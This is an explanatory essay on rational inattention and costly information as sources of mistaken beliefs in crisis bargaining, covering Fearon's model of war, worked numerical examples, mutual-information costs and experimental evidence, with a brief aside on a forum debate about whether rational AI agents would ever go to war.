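# Rational inattention and costly information as sources of mistaken beliefs in crises

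## Why rational agents might fight, and the claim that mistaken beliefs would not be the reason

Rational inattention is the theory that agents choose what to learn, and how much, by weighing how far the information would improve their decision against the cost of getting it. The theory comes from economics, but it applies just as well to crises. Two states in a dispute, or two AI systems with different goals, each have reason to find out how strong the other is and what it would fight for. Finding out takes money, time and computation, and it can expose the agent that tries. An agent that takes this into account will stop learning before it is certain, so it will sometimes be wrong.

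Whether such errors can start a fight between two rational parties depends on why rational parties would fight at all. Political scientists study that question with models of crisis bargaining, a negotiation that either side can end by fighting.

### War as a costly lottery

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He started from the puzzle of why two sides would fight rather than settle. Both lose something by fighting, so both would do better to adopt at once whatever division of the disputed territory or money the war would end in.

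Fearon made the puzzle exact by treating war as a costly lottery. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes the whole prize, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. A's expected payoff from war is therefore p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B. These add up to less than 1, while a peaceful division distributes the whole prize. So any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B is better for both sides than fighting. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

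The result holds only if the sides can divide the prize and their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thought both assumptions mild. If a prize looks indivisible, one side can usually pay the other for it. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain.

Fearon saw two main reasons why rational sides can end up fighting even when a settlement would be better for both. The first is a commitment problem, in which a side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal. A rising power, for example, cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later strength, so a declining rival may attack now even though the two agree about every relevant fact. Such wars can occur without any mistaken belief, so better information would not prevent them.

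The second way starts from asymmetric information, where one side knows something relevant that the other does not, such as the quality of its army or its willingness to bear losses. Fearon argued that the cause of war "cannot be simply lack of information", because the informed side could tell the other what it knows and both could then avoid the losses of fighting. But the informed side has a reason to misrepresent what it knows. A side that seems stronger or more determined gets a better settlement, so a weak side has as much reason as a strong one to claim strength. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

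Fearon also proved a version of this for the case in which B can announce anything it likes, without penalty, before A makes its demand. In any equilibrium in which A does not choose its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B could make no announcement. A riskier signal, such as mobilising troops, can convey resolve because a less resolved state would not dare to send it, but it does so by creating a real danger of war.

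### A rival that is strong or weak

Suppose an agent and its rival dispute a prize worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. The rival would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The rival knows which it is, but the agent knows only that the rival is strong with probability q. The agent offers the rival a share of the prize, and the rival either accepts it or fights.

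A strong rival's war payoff is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and a weak rival's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. (Assume that a rival accepts an offer equal to its war payoff; it would accept a slightly larger one anyway.) Both types therefore accept an offer of 0.6, which leaves the agent with 0.4. Only a weak rival accepts 0.3, which leaves the agent with 0.7. A strong rival fights instead, and the agent wins with probability 0.3, so its expected payoff is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

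No other offer is worth considering. Anything above 0.6 is a gift, anything between 0.3 and 0.6 pays the weak rival more without satisfying the strong one, and anything below 0.3 means war with both. So the agent compares a certain 0.4 with

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.7 − 0.5q,

and the low offer is better whenever q is below 0.6.

| Agent's policy | Payoff against a strong rival | Payoff against a weak rival | Average at q = 0.3 |
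|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Offer 0.3 | 0.2 (war) | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Learn the type first, at no cost | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.61 |

When q = 0.3, the agent makes the low offer and fights 30% of the time. Its reasoning is sound and its probability is accurate. It accepts the risk of fighting because the low offer gives it a higher expected utility.

An agent whose first offer is refused cannot safely conclude that it faces a strong rival and raise its offer to 0.6. A weak rival that expects a better second offer will refuse the first one too, and then the agent learns nothing from the refusal. The danger of war also does not depend on the rule of one offer and one answer. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold for every bargaining procedure, with any number of rounds or mediators, in which either side can reject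 any settlement and fight. Their method relies on the fact that any equilibrium outcome of a procedure can also be reached by one in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. They found that when the sides are unsure about each other's strength and the losses from war are small enough, every procedure carries some probability of war.

The same reasoning applies to the example. Any procedure that always ends in peace must give a weak rival as much as a strong one, because otherwise the weak rival would pretend to be strong. A strong rival will not take less than 0.6, so the agent keeps at most 0.4 whichever rival it meets. But at q = 0.3 the agent expects 0.41 from going straight to war (0.5 against a weak rival, 0.2 against a strong one), so it would reject the procedure. The margin is only 0.01. Had war cost each side 0.11, the agent could have kept 0.41 in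 peace and expected only 0.40 from war. A wholly peaceful procedure would then have been possible, though an agent free to set its own terms would still have preferred to risk war.

Uncertainty about a rival's costs is less of an obstacle to peace than uncertainty about its strength. If both sides know p, each can take a share equal to its chance of winning, and then neither prefers to fight, however low its costs. Fey and Ramsay found that some procedures avoid war altogether in this case, but the side making the demands may not use such a procedure. In Fearon's model, where A is unsure only about B's costs, A could avoid war by demanding exactly p. Suppose that B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4 and that A's cost is 0.1. If A demands p + z, it gains an extra z with probability 1 − z/0.4 and loses 0.1 with probability z/0.4. A's best choice is z = 0.15, which leads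 to war 37.5% of the time.

### What it would be worth to know

So far the agent has had no way to find out what kind of rival it faces. Fearon's result about optimal demands also assumes that A cannot learn B's private information. But armies have spies, satellites and analysts, so a side that cannot trust what its rival tells it may still be able to find out for itself. The next question is how valuable that information would be.

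An agent that knew the rival's type would offer 0.6 to a strong rival and 0.3 to a weak one. At q = 0.3 it would earn 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61 on average, against 0.55 without the knowledge. The difference, 0.06, is the value of information, which is how much more the agent expects to earn if it learns the rival's type before deciding. The whole gain comes from strong rivals, because the agent would keep 0.4 in peace with them instead of getting 0.2 from war.

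The learning cost, k, is a one-off deduction from the agent's payoff for getting a complete answer. If k is 0.04, the agent gets the answer, and there is no war. If k is 0.08, getting the answer leaves it with 0.53 and staying ignorant leaves it with 0.55, so it stays ignorant and fights in three crises out of ten. The rival is no worse off, since a strong rival gets 0.6 from the war or from the settlement and a weak one gets 0.3 either way. In this example, the two sides together lose less from occasional war than they would if the agent got the answer. Third parties who suffer from the war may still prefer that the agent get it.

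The value of the answer depends on how likely the agent already thinks it is that the rival is strong. Below q = 0.6, the value is 0.2q, which grows as strong rivals become more common. Above q = 0.6, the agent makes the high offer anyway, which already prevents war, so the answer would only let it offer weak rivals less. Its value is then 0.3 × (1 − q). The value peaks at 0.12 when q = 0.6, where the agent is indifferent between the two offers. If learning the answer costs more than 0.12, the agent will not do so, whatever it believes.

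### Ignorance, error and bias

The example gives reason to be more careful about calling a leader irrational or deluded for going to war on a false estimate. People often use this description, but it can refer to three different conditions.

The agent is ignorant when it does not know the rival's type. It is in error when it acts on a mistaken belief, meaning a belief that leads to an action it would not have taken had it known the facts. At q = 0.3 the agent is ignorant in every crisis. In seven out of ten this does no harm, because the rival is weak and the agent offers 0.3, as it would have with full knowledge. In the other three it is in error. Errors need not end in war. An agent with q = 0.7 always offers 0.6, so when the rival is weak there is no war, but the agent gives away 0.3 more than it needed to.

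An agent's beliefs are calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out true, so that among rivals it gives a 30% chance of being strong, 30% are strong. A biased agent's probabilities are off in a consistent direction. If it believes q is 0.3 when the truth is 0.7, it makes the low offer, fights 70% of the time and averages 0.35, when the high offer would have brought it 0.4. If it believes q is 0.7 when the truth is 0.3, it makes the high offer and never fights, but it gets 0.4 when the low offer would have averaged 0.55. If it believes q is 0.3 when the truth is 0.5, the bias has no effect, because the low offer is better at both probabilities.

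A calibrated agent can therefore hold a mistaken belief, so no single war can show whether the leader who misjudged it was biased, and a collection of wars is not much better evidence. The agent in the example fights only when the rival is strong, so in every war it has overrated its chances, putting them at 0.51 when they were 0.3. A list of wars leaves out the peaceful crises, in which the same belief served the agent well. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whose work Fearon discusses, attributed the shared confidence that precedes wars to moods and the evasion of reality. He may often be right, but calibrated leaders would also leave a record of wars in which they had overrated their chances.

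Russia's war with Japan in 1904 shows how hard it is to tell why leaders misjudge their chances. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon traces much of the disagreement to what Japan knew and Russia did not. Japan's far better intelligence service had given the Japanese a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved over the previous decade. They could not share this knowledge, because the Russians would not have believed a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. But outsiders could learn some of it, since the British, recently allied with Japan, had a better idea of its capabilities than other Europeans did. Perhaps the Russians could have found out more but thought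 it not worth the trouble, or perhaps contempt for the Japanese kept them from looking.

Fearon would not have counted every explanation based on costly learning as one about rational agents. He followed the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational agents with the same information must reach the same beliefs. If two general staffs study the same facts and disagree because war is complicated, that is bounded rationality by his definition, a limit on their ability to reason. Under rational inattention, by contrast, an agent that could work out the answer but decides the computation isn't worth the effort is choosing rationally. Fearon suspected that bounded rationality might matter more than secrets about capabilities. If such secrets were important, leaders should lower their estimate of winning when an opponent stands firm, and he knew of no clear case in any crisis of a leader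 doing so. This is a good reason to be cautious about assuming that leaders in past crises had calibrated beliefs.

### The claim that rational agents would agree

The boldest version of the opposing view comes from a discussion about AI. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a June 2017 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, compares the problem of trusting another AI with that of trusting a modified version of oneself. In the comments, one participant argued that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, since each can fake the evidence of its goals. Another replied that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war".

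According to this argument, war wastes resources and happens only because two agents expect different outcomes from it, in which case at least one of them has "wrong and self-harming beliefs". Sufficiently rational agents would have no such beliefs. They would agree on how a war would probably go, divide the resources in that proportion, and keep what the war would have destroyed. On this view, a notion of rationality does not deserve the name if agents who satisfy it predictably do worse than they could.

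The claim has some basis in theory. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents who start from the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. In a war that both sides must choose, each side's readiness to fight should make the other doubt its own estimate. Fey and Ramsay modelled such a case in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) and found no war in any equilibrium. The defence in the thread also covers agents with different priors. An agent that thinks heads is 90% likely makes the same choices as one that thinks heads is 50% likely but cares nine times as much about what happens on heads as on tails. When making a deal, agents can therefore treat differences in prior beliefs as differences in values, which they can bargain over.

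One commenter in the thread cited Fearon, setting aside commitment problems because a superintelligence might be able to bind itself. The commenter focused on private information, arguing that when war is a real possibility, each agent has reason to hide what it knows and exaggerate its strength. Someone answered that the agents could agree to exchange information before bargaining and promise a larger share to whichever side proved a hidden advantage. The first commenter doubted this would help, guessing that a lack of information severe enough to make agents fight might also keep them from agreeing to the exchange. Others pointed out that an agent can lose an advantage by revealing it.

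The argument depends on an undefended premise, that the relevant facts can be learned at negligible cost. The thread comes closest to stating it in the remark that "sharing all information is doable", but something can be doable and still be costly. With k = 0, the agent in the example always learns the rival's type and never fights. With k = 0.08 and q = 0.3, it is just as rational but fights 30% of the time. Its belief is wrong in those cases but not self-harming, because correcting it would have cost more than it was worth. Nor does the agent do predictably worse than it could, since it could only have obtained the payoff of 0.61 minus the cost of learning the rival's type.

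The claim can be repaired by making its premise explicit, and in that form it is not weak. In the example, information is worth 6% of the prize, so its value grows with the prize. If the dispute is over something worth a billion dollars, the agent should be willing to pay up to $60 million to learn what kind of rival it faces, and many facts about a rival cost far less than that. A defender can add that more capable agents will learn at lower cost. Both points concern prices, but an agent seldom faces a single price for the whole truth. It can usually buy a partial answer for less, and must then decide how much to learn.

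## How much a rational agent chooses to learn

A government that has just received a threat can read the rival's newspapers, buy satellite images of its bases or bribe one of its officials. Each source would reduce the government's uncertainty somewhat, at a different price, and probably none would eliminate it. A theory of how much information a rational agent would buy needs a way to measure how much that information reduces uncertainty.

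In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims borrowed a measure of information from communications engineering. He assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so much per second. People with this limit react sluggishly even to news that anyone can read for free. Most later work replaces the fixed capacity with a deduction from the agent's payoff for each unit of information, so an agent can take in more when more is at stake.

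*Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), contrasts the theory with many older models of learning, in which the agent either incurs a fixed cost and learns everything or learns nothing, as with the learning cost k. A rationally inattentive agent can choose a signal of any form, vague or sharp, about any aspect of the situation, and the cost depends on how informative the signal is.

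### Mutual information

The theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible states of the world have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. (Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.)

Suppose a rival has threatened to fight unless the agent gives way. The rival is either resolved, meaning it would carry out the threat, or bluffing. If the agent thinks the two are equally likely, the entropy is 0.693 nats, or one bit. The entropy is 0.325 nats if the agent is 90% sure that the rival is resolved, and zero if the agent is certain.

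The mutual information between a signal and the state is the entropy before the signal minus the average entropy after it. If an agent starts at even odds on whether a rival is resolved or bluffing, and consults a source that is right 88% of the time in either case, it ends up 88% sure one way or the other. The remaining entropy is 0.37 nats, so the source supplied about 0.33 nats. The definition uses an average because a single report can increase uncertainty. If an agent is 90% sure the rival is resolved and a source with 90% accuracy reports that the rival is bluffing, the agent ends up at even odds.

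Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a practical reason for measuring the cost of information this way. If an agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same, and designs them as efficiently as possible, its average cost is proportional to the mutual information. Because an agent can't ask a fraction of a question, the measure suits a government in a single crisis less well than an agent that faces many similar decisions and can design its questions for all of them together.

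### The agent's problem and its solution

The agent first chooses a signal, which means choosing how likely each possible report is in each state. It then receives a report, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Its aim is to maximise

expected payoff − κ × mutual information,

where κ is the unit cost of information, the price of one nat. (Economists usually write λ.)

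A rational agent needs at most one report for each action, because distinguishing between two reports that lead to the same action would waste resources. In effect, each report is a recommendation. A government deciding whether to give way would investigate whether its rival will fight, but not why, so it might be badly informed if it later had to make a different decision about the same rival.

Matějka and McKay proved that the best strategy has a simple form. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

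P(a | s) = p(a) e^(u(a,s)/κ) ÷ the sum of p(b) e^(u(b,s)/κ) over all actions b,

where u(a,s) is the payoff from action a in state s, and p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall, averaged across states. The formula is easier to read for two actions, as log odds:

ln [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = ln [p(a) / p(b)] + [u(a,s) − u(b,s)] / κ.

The first term on the right favours one action by the same amount in every state. It reflects the agent's prior beliefs, and the agent's best strategy determines its size. The second term is the true difference in payoff, divided by the cost of information. The true payoffs dominate the choice when this cost is low, and the first term dominates when it is high. All the randomness in the choice comes from the signal, because the agent takes whichever action looks best after seeing it.

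Errors are therefore most common where they reduce the payoff least. If the agent initially leans toward neither action and κ is 0.5, it picks the worse of two actions 45% of the time when the payoffs differ by 0.1, but only 0.25% of the time when they differ by 3. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer who rarely rejects an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one but often gets the marginal cases wrong.

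### Is the rival bluffing?

In the case of the threat, suppose that the right action is to give way to a resolved rival and to stand firm against a bluffing one. The right action pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0, so the stakes S are 1. With even odds neither action has a head start, and the agent's error rate is

ε = 1 / (1 + e^(S/κ)).

The same result follows from comparing the marginal benefit and marginal cost of accuracy. Lowering the error rate ε by a small amount δ gains the agent S × δ and raises its information cost by κ × ln((1 − ε)/ε) × δ. The agent stops learning when these two amounts are equal. Because the logarithm grows without limit as ε approaches zero, the agent always stops short of certainty.

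| Unit cost κ | Error rate | Nats bought | Spent on information | Payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

At κ = 0.5, becoming certain would reduce the agent's payoff by 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.35, leaving it with 0.65. It does better by settling for being 88% sure, which leaves it with 0.72. Its beliefs are calibrated, since it is right 88% of the time, but in 6% of all crises it still stands firm against a rival that intends to fight.

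As the price of information drops, an agent's spending on it first rises, then falls once the agent can learn nearly everything for very little. An agent with a small intelligence budget may therefore be very well informed or very poorly informed.

Now suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that the rival is resolved. At κ = 0.5 it gathers no information and always gives way, so it is wrong whenever the rival is bluffing, which is 10% of the time. It gathers nothing because the beliefs at which it stops learning do not depend on where it started. From even odds, it stopped at 88% because greater confidence was not worth the information needed to reach it, so an agent that starts at 90% is already past the point where it would stop.

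The price at which it starts to look follows from a general condition in the review by Maćkowiak and colleagues. An agent that always gives way does best never to consider standing firm if

0.9 × e^(−S/κ) + 0.1 × e^(S/κ) ≤ 1.

With S = 1, this holds as long as e^(1/κ) is at most 9, so the agent looks only when κ is below 1/ln 9, or about 0.455. If the agent puts probability q on the more likely state, the threshold for κ is S / ln(q/(1 − q)). This threshold falls slowly as the agent becomes more confident, to 0.22 at q = 99% and 0.14 at q = 99.9%.

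Just below the threshold, the agent learns only a little. At κ = 0.4 it still gives way to 74% of bluffing rivals. At κ = 0.2 it gives way to 6% of them and wrongly stands firm against fewer than one resolved rival in a thousand. Its overall error rate is 0.7%, the same as when it started from even odds, but nearly all the errors now involve bluffing rivals, the kind it did not expect. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that rational inattention can explain in the same way why governments and firms prepare too little for rare events such as pandemics and financial crises.

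As with the strong or weak rival, the error leads to war only if the prior favors standing firm. An agent that is 90% sure its rival is bluffing stands firm every time and fights in one crisis out of ten, but it then learns that the threat was real. An agent that always gives way never learns whether the threat was real, so experience does little to correct a mistaken prior.

The example treats the two errors as equally bad, but a needless war is usually worse than a needless concession, and the threshold is sensitive to this difference. If the agent that expects a bluff would lose 1.1 by standing firm against a resolved rival, and still 1 by giving way to a bluffing one, it would start gathering information at κ = 0.5. So a rationally inattentive agent will still check for an unlikely war if that war would be bad enough, and how bad it must be depends on κ.

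### When evidence arrives over time

In the formula, the error rate depends only on the ratio of stakes to unit cost, and it falls extremely fast as that ratio grows. At a ratio of 10 the agent is wrong about once in 22,000 cases, and at a ratio of 100 the chance of error is negligible. If the formula is right, agents with a great deal at stake should make almost no mistakes on questions of this kind.

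But the result depends on using mutual information to measure the cost of information, and that measure does not fit much of the evidence about a rival. An analyst who watches a rival's army for signs of mobilisation gets a little noisy evidence each day, and each day of watching costs about the same. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this kind of problem, called sequential sampling, in the 1940s. The best plan is to update the odds after each observation and stop once they favour either conclusion strongly enough.

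The cost of such a plan is easy to derive. Let β be the cost of watching for as long as the evidence takes, on average, to move the log odds by one unit towards the truth. An agent that starts from even odds and accepts an error rate of ε stops when the log odds reach ln((1 − ε)/ε) in favour of either answer. With probability 1 − ε it stops on the correct side, and with probability ε on the wrong one. On average, then, the log odds have moved (1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) towards the truth. The agent chooses ε to minimise its expected loss from errors plus the cost of watching:

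Sε + β(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε).

| Stakes ÷ unit cost (β or κ) | Error rate with sequential sampling | Error rate with mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1.1% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

With sequential sampling, an agent's error rate is roughly proportional to the cost of observing, so a tenfold drop in that cost reduces its mistakes to about a tenth.

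β and κ are the costs of different things, so starting both agents at the same error rate is fairer than comparing them in the same column. At κ = 0.5, the agent whose cost depends on mutual information errs 12% of the time, as does an agent that samples over time when β is about 0.089. If both costs then fall to a tenth of these values, the first agent errs about twice in a billion cases and the second about once in a hundred.

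The difference comes from the cost of getting close to certainty. Suppose that a satellite pass gives the right answer 80% of the time, and that the errors of different passes are independent. Starting from even odds, the first pass supplies 0.193 nats of information, and the second supplies only 0.126 on average because the agent is already less unsure. Under the mutual-information cost, the second pass therefore costs a third less than the first, even though the satellite uses the same amount of fuel. The cost of each further pass approaches zero as the agent approaches certainty, and going from even odds to complete certainty costs only 0.693κ. If every pass costs the same, the agent cannot reach certainty at any finite cost.

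Economists have studied costs of the second kind. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite Morris and Strack, who related the cost of information to the cost of sequential sampling. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz derived a cost with the form used above from assumptions that include two independent observations together costing the sum of their separate costs. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) showed that the choice rule also depends on the cost, since other measures of information lead to other formulas for the probability of each action.

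Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a benchmark, like a standard production function in economics, but do not claim that it is right everywhere. They think it fits best when the agent can ask exactly the question it cares about. Someone who must judge whether a screen shows more red balls or more blue ones has to count, which is much harder when the split is 49 to 51 than when it is 10 to 90. If a knowledgeable person can tell them which colour is more common, both cases are equally easy. An agent with an informant in the rival's cabinet has something like that knowledgeable person to ask, while an agent that counts tanks from orbit is in the same position as the person counting balls.

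An agent may still choose not to look after the change in information cost. An agent that samples over time stops once its confidence reaches a certain level, and if its prior is already past that level, it never starts. In the example with a 90% prior, it starts to watch only when β is below about 0.075. So the neglect of unlikely possibilities in the bluffing-rival example is fairly robust, but the near-disappearance of error at high stakes is not.

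### Following a rival that changes

So far the rival has had one fixed type, so what the agent learned about it stayed true. Real rivals build weapons, lose allies and change leaders. An agent estimating a quantity that changes has to keep learning just to keep its estimate as accurate as it already is.

Suppose that the rival's strength follows a random walk. Each period it rises or falls by a random amount, normally distributed with variance σ², and these changes add up. The agent can take in C bits per period, as in Sims's original version with a fixed capacity. For a normally distributed quantity, each bit cuts the variance of the agent's error to a quarter, so C bits divide it by 2^(2C). Let V be the error variance after the agent has taken in this period's information. Before the next period's information arrives, the variance has grown to V + σ². It settles down when the new information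 exactly offsets the growth:

V = (V + σ²) / 2^(2C), which gives V = σ² / (2^(2C) − 1).

The error variance settles at σ² if the agent takes in half a bit per period, at σ²/3 with one bit and at σ²/15 with two bits. No finite capacity brings it to zero. If a rival becomes more changeable and the agent takes in the same amount of information as before, the agent's beliefs become less accurate. If the typical size of the rival's changes doubles, an agent that takes in one bit per period needs about 1.85 bits to keep its old accuracy.

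The agent's estimate also lags behind events, because the agent gives some weight to what it believed last period. If the rival's strength suddenly jumps, the average gap between the estimate and the truth shrinks by a factor of 2^(2C) each period. When C is one bit per period, a quarter of the gap remains after one period. When C is a tenth of a bit, half remains after five. Meanwhile the agent errs in a consistent direction, which an observer who saw only this episode might take for prejudice, although the errors average out over many rises and falls.

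An agent with no fixed capacity for information chooses its own accuracy when each unit of information lowers its payoff by κ. Suppose it also loses r times the square of its error. For a single estimate, a formula in the review by Maćkowiak and colleagues implies that the agent reduces its error variance to κ/(2r), or learns nothing if the variance is already below that level. If the agent is tracking a rival that drifts over time, each period in which it learns nothing adds σ² to the variance, so the estimate eventually becomes bad enough to be worth improving.

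The expression κ/(2r) also qualifies the comparison of cost functions. The agent here faces a mutual-information cost, yet cutting the unit cost of information to a tenth reduces its error variance only to a tenth. The much sharper fall in error in the case of the bluffing rival depended on both the mutual-information cost and a yes-or-no question. When an agent needs to know how strong its rival is, and small errors reduce its payoff, a lower information cost makes the errors smaller but does not eliminate them.

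### Experiments with coloured balls

Economists have tested the theory mostly on individuals. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) developed a way to check whether some cost of information could explain a person's choices. In simple experiments, they found that people adjust their attention to incentives.

Dean and Neligh (2018) built on that work with four experiments in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed subjects a screen of red and blue balls and asked them to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. The subjects knew the probability of each possible number in advance. They had no time limit and paid nothing to look, so a subject willing to make the effort could have counted the balls and chosen correctly every time, but subjects generally did not.

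The first experiment tested rational inattention against theories in which choice is random but attention does not respond to incentives. Those theories imply that adding a new option can never make people choose an existing one more often, whereas rational inattention allows this. Matějka and McKay had described a case in which someone takes a safe option without gathering information, because a risky alternative is unlikely to be better. Adding a third option that brings a large gain in one state and a large loss in the other makes it worth finding out which state holds. Having found out, the person will sometimes choose the risky alternative they had ignored. Dean and Neligh tested such a case and found the effect.

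In the second experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct answer. A cost of information could explain the results only if subjects made the best use of whatever they had evidently learned and were no less accurate when more money was at stake. Most subjects (81%) showed no significant violation of either requirement, though Dean and Neligh concede that this was an undemanding test. The costs they inferred varied widely between subjects.

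The mutual-information cost did worse. It predicts that doubling the reward squares the odds of a correct answer, so someone who is right 75% of the time, at odds of three to one, should be right 90% of the time for twice the reward and 98.8% for four times the reward. Most of Dean and Neligh's subjects responded less strongly than this. Sequential sampling predicts a weaker response, with accuracy rising from 75% to 86% and then 93%. The finding is in that direction, though a weak response could have other causes, such as a limit to how carefully people can look at a screen.

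A third experiment changed the prior probabilities. Subjects used this information well, and few neglected the base rates. The results were mixed on the more specific prediction that the beliefs at which people stop learning do not depend on their priors. This property explained why an agent with a 90% prior does not look, so the exact threshold of 0.455 is less reliable than the general point that confident agents look less.

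The fourth experiment tested whether some states are harder to tell apart than others. Under the mutual-information cost, an agent should be equally accurate in any two states that call for the same action. But subjects were better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50. The models that fitted the data best made similar states more costly to distinguish and replaced the standard cost with a more flexible one.

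This matters for judging a rival's strength, because the decision whether to fight often depends on close comparisons. If an agent takes repeated noisy counts of a rival's missiles, β rises with the inverse square of the difference it is trying to detect. For the same confidence, telling 50 missiles from 51 takes a hundred times as many counts as telling 50 from 60. An agent may therefore know whether its rival is much stronger or much weaker, yet be unable to gather enough information to tell which side is stronger when the two are nearly equal.

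### Mistaken beliefs about the pension age

People might take more care when more is at stake than the small rewards for counting balls. Hentall-MacCuish's *Costly Attention and Retirement* examines a more serious case, what women knew about their British State Pension Age, the earliest age at which a person can claim the state pension. In the period studied, it depended only on sex and date of birth, and anyone could look it up for free. A 1995 law scheduled a gradual rise in women's pension age from 60 to 65, starting in 2010, and a 2011 law accelerated the change. Among the women affected, 59% were wrong about their own pension age by more than a year when they were two to four years away from it.

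Hentall-MacCuish built a model in which households decide how much to learn about a pension age that the government might change again. He estimated the cost of attention from how people's beliefs changed over time. By his estimate, the average household would pay between £11 and £31 to learn its current pension age. That is very little compared with the basic pension, which was £107 a week in 2013. But people receive their pension whether or not they know in advance when it will start, so knowing earlier only helps them plan.

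The pattern of errors also fits the theory. People's beliefs became more accurate as they approached pension age, when the information was more useful. Women who were badly mistaken in their late fifties also changed their working lives less when they reached the pension age, as one would expect if those with the least reason to care had not looked it up. Small costs of attention had large effects. Many more people stop working at the pension age than their finances would suggest, and mistaken beliefs explained 51% of this excess among richer households when the model was also required to match the data on beliefs. Hentall-MacCuish calculated that raising the pension age could be up to 15% more effective at increasing employment in old age if letters informed people of their pension age.

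These are estimates from a model, since nobody observed the cost of attention directly. Other researchers explain the same drop in employment by supposing that people treat the official age as a reference point. Still, the case shows that mistaken beliefs can be common even when the fact is simple, public and free to look up, and nobody is trying to hide it.

### From individuals to crises

Neither the balls nor the pensions are much like a crisis. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly, with plenty of information available, because people then have time to learn which information is worth having. A manager who reads hundreds of job applications knows where to look on each one. A driver who has a second to react when the car in front bursts a tyre probably does not pick out the most useful information. An intelligence service that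 watches the same rival for decades resembles the manager, but a cabinet with two days to answer an ultimatum may be closer to the driver.

The agent also decides whether to look on the basis of its prior, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 90% sure that the rival is resolved when the true frequency is 80%. At κ = 0.5 it does not look, and it errs 20% of the time. With the correct prior it would have looked and erred 12% of the time. After subtracting the cost of looking, the agent loses only about 0.013 from this mistake, but an outside party that cares about the errors themselves would see a much larger difference. Bulutay attributes part of what looks like rational inattention to people overestimating the accuracy of what they already believe. Someone who sees only that a government failed to investigate cannot tell whether the cost of investigating was too high or the government was too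 sure of itself.

There is a little evidence on organisations. In *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, Jeong (2025) used US airlines' decisions about which markets to enter to infer how much they knew about their likely profits. He estimated that low-cost carriers acquire less precise information than other airlines and spend less on acquiring it. His method assumes that the airlines were rationally inattentive, so the result illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

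Airlines, like states, have competitors that make their own decisions. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) is among the papers that extend the theory to games in which every player chooses what to learn. People may find such games especially hard. In a laboratory experiment by Spurlino, subjects reasoned much less strategically than they might have, largely because they had trouble predicting what their opponents would know.

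## Paying to learn one's own strength before bargaining

In the examples so far, an agent chose how much to learn and its rival did not react to that choice. In a negotiation, the rival will react if it can. A government makes a different offer to an opponent it thinks is well informed than to one it thinks is uninformed, and that offer affects whether the opponent's information was worth acquiring.

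*Learning When to Fight*, a working paper by Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), models a state that can spend resources to learn its own strength. States often don't know how strong they are. An army that has not fought for decades cannot be sure how its officers and equipment will perform, and a government may have little idea how voters would react to a war. Gibilisco and colleagues mention the Zapad exercises of 1999, which Russia ran partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. American presidents also tried to gauge privately how much a war would hurt them politically at home before fighting Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

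### A secret test of strength

A proposer and a receiver dispute a prize worth 1, and at first neither knows how strong the receiver is. The receiver can pay the learning cost k to find out exactly. The proposer sees neither the result nor whether the receiver paid. The proposer then makes a single offer. If the receiver refuses, they fight.

The receiver's strength, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −δ/2 and δ/2, so δ measures how uncertain both sides are. In the simplest version, strength affects only the receiver's chance of winning, which is its average chance plus s.

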